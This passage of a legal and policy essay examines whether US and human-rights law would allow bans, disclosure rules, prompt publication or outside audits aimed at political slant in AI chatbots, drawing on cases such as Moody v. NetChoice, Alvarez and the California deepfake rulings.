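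A ruling on social media could matter more. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law limiting children's use of personalised feeds. He found that Meta, YouTube and TikTok had not shown their feeds to be expressive, because predicting what will interest a user involves no expressive judgement. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the decision as a misreading of precedent. If other courts follow the ruling, a company that trains its chatbot only to please users may have a weak claim to First Amendment protection, while a company with written rules for political answers would have a better one.

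Courts would probably protect an AI's ordinary answer about a tax or a candidate, at least for the reader's sake. The case for protection is stronger than in *Garcia* because the answer informs an adult about public affairs, and the government usually wants to restrict it because of its effect on opinion.

### Bias, lies and threats

If AI answers are speech, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the main obstacle to a law against political slant. Texas had barred the largest social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had limited how platforms could treat candidates and news organisations. Republican leaders in both states accused the platforms of bias against conservatives.

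The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority nevertheless said that choosing and arranging posts for a main feed is expressive, and that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". A law that fined companies because their chatbots leaned left would have the same purpose as the Texas law. But the cases did not involve chatbots, and the majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered, in a separate opinion that Judge Conway relied on, whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to a language model.

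Lies have some protection too. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a member of a California water board had falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, which was a federal crime. The Court struck down the law, six to three. The six justices disagreed about how strict a test to apply, but agreed that a false statement does not lose all protection just because it is false. The government can still punish fraud, perjury and defamation, where the lie does a particular kind of harm. So it could not punish an invented figure about a tariff's cost without something more, such as proof that the company had deceived customers about its product.

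*Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) concerned an Ohio law that made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly publish a false statement about a candidate. In 2010 an anti-abortion group planned a billboard accusing Steve Driehaus, a Democratic congressman, of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion", because he had supported President Obama's health-care law. Whether the accusation was true depended on how one read that law's rules on insurance subsidies. Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission, and a commission panel found probable cause by two votes to one. The billboard company refused to display the message after Driehaus's lawyers threatened it with legal action.

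The Supreme Court held unanimously that the group could challenge the law without waiting for a prosecution, but did not decide whether the law was constitutional. In 2016 an appeals court struck the law down because it covered false statements that did not matter, did not screen out frivolous complaints, and could not guarantee a ruling before the election. The court did so even though the commission was politically balanced, with three members from each main party and one independent.

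*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned pressure from an official rather than a rule. The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies, but they may not threaten companies to suppress speech.

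A company could cite *Vullo* against an attorney general who demanded its records over an unflattering ranking of presidents. It would have to prove a threat, which is difficult when the official asks politely and the company already knows what the official's office can do. Users would have an even harder time suing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court ruled that people who blamed federal pressure for the removal of posts lacked standing, because they could not link that pressure closely enough to the platforms' decisions about them.

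### The election deepfake rulings

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her presidential campaign. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and that September he signed two bills about them.

The first, AB 2839, restricted deceptive altered media about candidates in the 120 days before an election. It covered fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects, but not flattering ones. It also required parody to carry a label in lettering so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. Judge John Mendez struck down the law in August 2025, finding that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). He accepted that deepfakes may threaten elections but wrote that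 the problem "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat", The Washington Times (2025) reported.

The second, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label such media. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) is based on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Mendez did not rule on whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment. Section 230 would probably protect a chatbot company less, because the company's own product writes the answers.

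Montana tried a milder approach, requiring a disclaimer on negative political advertisements that contain AI-generated material. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found that law likely unconstitutional too (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026), in a case brought by a political action committee accused of breaking it (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). Requiring labels only on negative advertisements burdens criticism but not praise, so the same rule for chatbots would favour incumbents.

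### The human-rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects the right to seek, receive and impart information. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects a similar right. Governments may restrict this right only if the restriction passes three tests.

*Legality* means that the law is clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids, and does not leave officials free to decide that for themselves. A ban on "unfair political influence by AI" would probably fail this test.

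A *legitimate aim* is one the treaties allow, such as protecting public order or the rights of others. Protecting voters' freedom to choose would qualify, but protecting a minister from embarrassment would not.

*Proportionality* requires a restriction to do some good and to limit speech no more than necessary. If a label would solve the problem, a ban is hard to justify. A heavy fine can also make an otherwise acceptable rule disproportionate.

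American judges usually begin by asking whether a rule depends on what someone said, and if it does, the government rarely wins. The European Court of Human Rights also protects political speech strongly, but it weighs a restriction against its purpose, so more rules survive. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The ban had stopped an animal-rights group from broadcasting an advertisement about the treatment of primates. The majority emphasized that Parliament had considered narrower rules and that the group could still use other media, including the internet.

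The court has been less tolerant of punishment for false election claims. During Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, a lawyer named Sergiy Salov handed out a few copies of a forged newspaper reporting that President Leonid Kuchma was dead. A Ukrainian court gave him a suspended five-year sentence. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European court found a violation of Article 10, partly because few people had seen the paper, Salov himself had doubted the story, and the penalty was severe.

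### The argument from freedom of thought

Free-speech law mostly limits governments, but some argue that governments also have a duty to protect people from manipulation. Both treaties protect freedom of thought, and the Covenant also protects the right to hold opinions "without interference". These rights are absolute while a thought remains private, so a government cannot justify violating them by citing a good purpose. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, wrote in 1996 that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind".

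Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN expert on freedom of religion or belief, developed the idea in a 2021 report to the General Assembly. He argued that freedom of thought includes protection against the impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. He suggested considering consent, concealment, imbalances of power and harm when deciding whether an influence is permissible. A company that secretly trained a popular chatbot to turn voters against a railway would be acting without users' consent, concealing its influence and exploiting an imbalance of power.

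The argument has some force, because a voter's right to read and speak is worth less if somebody else has covertly shaped what she thinks. But an absolute right is dangerous when its boundaries are vague. Under Article 19, a government that restricts speech must show that the restriction is proportionate. If it could call persuasive speech a violation of freedom of thought, it might claim that it no longer had to show this. It could then restrict dissidents' speech by invoking a right meant to protect them.

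That danger shrinks if the absolute protection covers only extreme interference, such as drugging people, forcing them to profess a belief, or influencing them below the level of awareness. Governments would have to justify rules about other kinds of influence under the ordinary three-part test. Protecting freedom of thought would still be a legitimate reason for such rules, and a good reason to require that users be told about hidden aims. Freedom of thought also limits governments. An agency that ordered a company to steer users away from an opposition party would be engaging in the manipulation it was supposed to prevent.

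### Three kinds of ban

Suppose a state is about to vote on borrowing $4 billion for a railway that the governor supports. A chatbot correctly tells a voter that the state's last three rail projects went an average of 40% over budget, and that this one may too. An official who works for the governor wants the answer changed.

A *ban by technique* forbids manipulative methods on any subject, as Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act does. Under such a ban, the official could argue that the chatbot exploited the voter's fear of waste or left out the railway's benefits. As with the steel tariff, supporters and opponents of the policy tend to disagree about whether the fear was exaggerated and which facts were relevant.

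A US court would probably strike down a ban on manipulative techniques as applied to a chatbot's political answers. Appeals to fear and one-sided arguments are normal in campaigns, and after *Alvarez* even a lie is not punishable without some other harm. Judges would also worry that companies could not tell what was forbidden. A ban limited to subliminal signals would be more likely to survive, but text chatbots hardly use them. Human-rights courts would be more receptive if the law defined each technique and required serious harm, though such a law would still miss persuasion that relies on selected true facts.

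A *ban by subject* might forbid chatbots from recommending how to vote, as Brazil's does. An official can easily tell whether an answer says "vote no". But if the ban also covers answers that disfavour one side, the official can use it against the figures on cost overruns, even though they are true.

In the United States, even a short ban on chatbots recommending how to vote around an election would probably fail. Alabama once made it a crime to urge people on election day to vote a certain way, and prosecuted a newspaper editor for an editorial. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court held that no test of reasonableness could save such a law. A chatbot ban would still deprive readers of political speech when they most wanted it, even if, as the state might argue, a chatbot is not a newspaper and its company has no opinion to express. In Europe, *Animal Defenders* suggests that a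 short ban on recommendations could survive if voters had other sources of advice. A ban on accurate information that hurts one side would be much harder to defend. Neither ban would stop a company from secretly slanting answers about immigration in a year without an election.

A *ban on false statements about how to vote* covers matters such as the polling day, place and hours, and the documents a voter needs. The official compares the chatbot's answer with the published rules. The ban doesn't cover rail costs, so it gives the governor no power over the chatbot's answer about them.

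American courts would be most likely to accept a ban on misleading voters about voting rules. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on political clothing at polling places, but added in a footnote that it did "not doubt" that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The Court was not ruling on such a law, though. In August 2026, before the midterms, another federal court exempted the Minnesota Voters Alliance from the state's law on election misinformation, as Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026) reported. When lawyers disagree about a voting rule, such as whether a group of former prisoners may vote, officials should not be able to punish the side that the government thinks is wrong.

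Intent is the other difficulty. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him of conspiring against people's right to vote, but an appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. When a chatbot gives the wrong election date, the error is usually unintentional. A law could require companies to correct such errors promptly once election officials report them, and penalize only companies that knowingly refuse.

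This duty would fit the human-rights test well, since it protects the vote itself and deprives users of nothing they would want. But it would cover very little political persuasion. A chatbot that gave every polling place correctly could still make up a figure for the cost of the railway without breaching the duty.

### Disclosure and the objection to compelled speech

A state could require companies to disclose who is trying to influence users, instead of banning answers. Under such a *disclosure rule*, a company would have to tell users if a construction firm had paid for favourable mentions of the railway, or if the company had deliberately trained its chatbot to support the project. An official would look for a contract or a training aim and would not have to judge the railway itself. The accurate answer about cost overruns would need no disclosure unless someone had paid for it or made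 defeating the railway a training objective.

A *publication rule* goes further by requiring every company to publish its system prompts and written rules for post-training, whether or not they contain a political aim. The official only checks that the documents are complete. Voters, journalists and rival companies can then decide whether an instruction is fair.

The objection to both is that the government would force companies to speak. The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, and a company might have to publish words that damage its reputation. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards a court might apply. *Strict scrutiny*, the usual standard for laws that dictate what someone must say, requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws survive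 it. For commercial speech, the *Central Hudson* test requires that the law directly serve a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.

The easiest standard for a government to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those costs, because the information was factual and uncontroversial and the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception. A chatbot company that hides a payment for recommending a washing machine is in a similar position.

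Political steering is harder to fit into this category. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required from centres that counsel women against abortion, partly because abortion is a controversial subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other controversial topics. The judges applied strict scrutiny, but suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

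Suppose a company's system prompt contains the instruction "Present the railway as a bad investment." A state could require the company to publish the prompt or to display a notice that reads "This chatbot manipulates voters." Both would reveal the steering, but the first requirement is far easier to defend because it asks for an existing document, while the notice makes the company adopt the state's opinion of its work. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and to avoid making companies use the government's description of a disputed issue.

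The main test so far is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data on twelve topics, including the data's sources and how the developers modified it. xAI argued that the law was an indirect attempt to influence its models' viewpoints. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, in a decision that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and that nothing in the law's wording suggested a plan to control what models say. He added that some consumers might use the summaries to avoid models they thought biased, and that they were entitled to do so.

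Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the case is now before the Ninth Circuit, which had published no decision by November 28, 2026. In a brief supporting transparency, the Knight Institute argues that large technology companies control information about how their systems work, and that disclosure lets users make informed decisions as consumers and citizens (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

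This is a good reply to the objection, because a company that publishes its instructions remains free to write any instruction it likes, and its readers learn more. The right to receive information, which companies use to defend their chatbots' answers, also supports disclosure. But a hostile government can do more with the documents than the reply implies. The governor's official might write to the company about a harmless instruction to mention costs before benefits, and the company might delete it to avoid trouble. *Vullo* forbids the official to threaten the company, and requiring agencies to publish their requests would expose the letter, but a nervous company may give in before either helps.

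Courts would probably accept a rule requiring disclosure of payments for commercial recommendations, but the precedents for political payments are mixed. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld, by eight votes to one, rules requiring political advertisements to name their sponsors. In 2019, a federal appeals court sided with newspapers against a Maryland law that made websites publish details of the political advertisements they carried. The judges were troubled that the law put the duty on publishers as well as advertisers. A rule requiring the construction firm to disclose its payment is therefore safer than one that binds only the chatbot company, though users might never see the firm's filing.

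A rule requiring companies to disclose deliberate steering is less certain to survive a legal challenge, because a company may deny that it steered anyone, and the label would force it to admit what it denies. Requiring a company to publish its existing instructions to its AI avoids that problem. European courts would accept any of these rules more readily, provided that companies could protect real trade secrets and remove details that would help attackers.

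None of these rules would stop the steering, because a company could openly train its chatbot to oppose the railway and users might not read the notice. Publishing the chatbot's written instructions also may not reveal a slant that comes from the choice of training examples.

### Outside audits without penalties

Researchers can look for such a slant from outside, for example with paired prompts. Universities or civil-society groups can run the tests and publish the results without any official judging the answers. A group's choice of questions may favour one side, but other groups can choose different ones. The First Amendment protects this research as the researchers' own speech.

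The law becomes more complicated if the state helps. Requiring companies to give qualified researchers access to their models does not make a company say anything, though companies might object to the cost or to the exposure of trade secrets. If the company must also publish its own assessment of whether it is biased about railways, the rule starts to resemble the reports the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024. And if the governor chooses the auditors, they may treat the figures on cost overruns as bias.

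A government may usually publish its own opinion of a company's speech. *Meese v. Keene* (1987) concerned three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain that the Justice Department had classed as "political propaganda" under a law on foreign agents. A California politician who wanted to show the films objected that the label would damage his reputation. The Supreme Court upheld the law because it did not stop anyone from showing the films. An official rating of chatbots might be lawful for the same reason, though it could make a chatbot's accurate answers less persuasive. Human-rights courts would probably have few objections to independent audits, but might ask whether an official rating was in effect a punishment.

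Unlike disclosure of deliberate steering, audits can reveal unintended slant. But they can't force a company to correct it, and an average score can miss steering aimed at a small group of users.

### The six rules compared

The table assumes that each rule is carefully drafted. The predictions cover general-purpose chatbots that answer political questions, and the U.S. predictions depend partly on cases that courts have not yet decided.

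| Rule | What an official must judge | Does that depend on viewpoint? | US courts | Human-rights courts | Harm left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by technique | Whether an answer persuades unfairly | Often in practice | Probably strike it down for political answers | Might accept it with exact definitions and a harm requirement | Selective use of true facts |
| Ban by subject | Whether an answer recommends a vote or, in a broad version, hurts one side | Little for recommendations, a great deal for "hurting" a side | Almost certainly strike it down | Might accept a short ban on recommendations | Slant on other subjects and hidden aims |
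| Ban on false statements about how to vote | Whether the answer matches the voting rules, and what the company knew | Rarely | Probably uphold it if narrow | Probably uphold it with modest penalties | False claims about candidates and policies |
| Disclosure of paid influence or deliberate steering | Whether a payment or a political aim existed | No, if the proof comes from records | Probably uphold it for commercial payments; uncertain for political steering | Probably uphold it | Open steering and unintended slant |
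| Publication of model instructions | Whether the documents are complete | No | Uncertain, but better than for a government-written label | Probably uphold it | Unwritten aims and slant from training text |
| Outside audits without penalties | Nothing, if auditors are independent | Not for officials, though auditors may have views | Uphold independent research; required access is less certain | Probably uphold them | Any slant the company declines to correct |

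### Rulings that come too late

A company or user may win in court too late to affect the election. An appeals court struck down Ohio's law more than five years after Susan B. Anthony List's billboard failed to appear. In Kohls's case, Judge Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks, before the 2024 vote. But a judge may refuse such an order to a company that delays, as happened to xAI in Minnesota. Each violation of the law xAI challenged can cost $500,000.

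A court victory may also protect only the party that sued. Raw Story described an exemption from Minnesota's election law that covered one group. If a court exempted one AI company from a ban on manipulative answers, its smaller rivals would still have to pay for their own lawsuits or make their chatbots refuse to answer.

Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring an agency to get a judge's approval before it orders a change to a chatbot, and by setting a deadline of a few days for appeals during a campaign. They can also let users challenge the rule in court, since a company that refuses all political questions has little reason to do so on their behalf.
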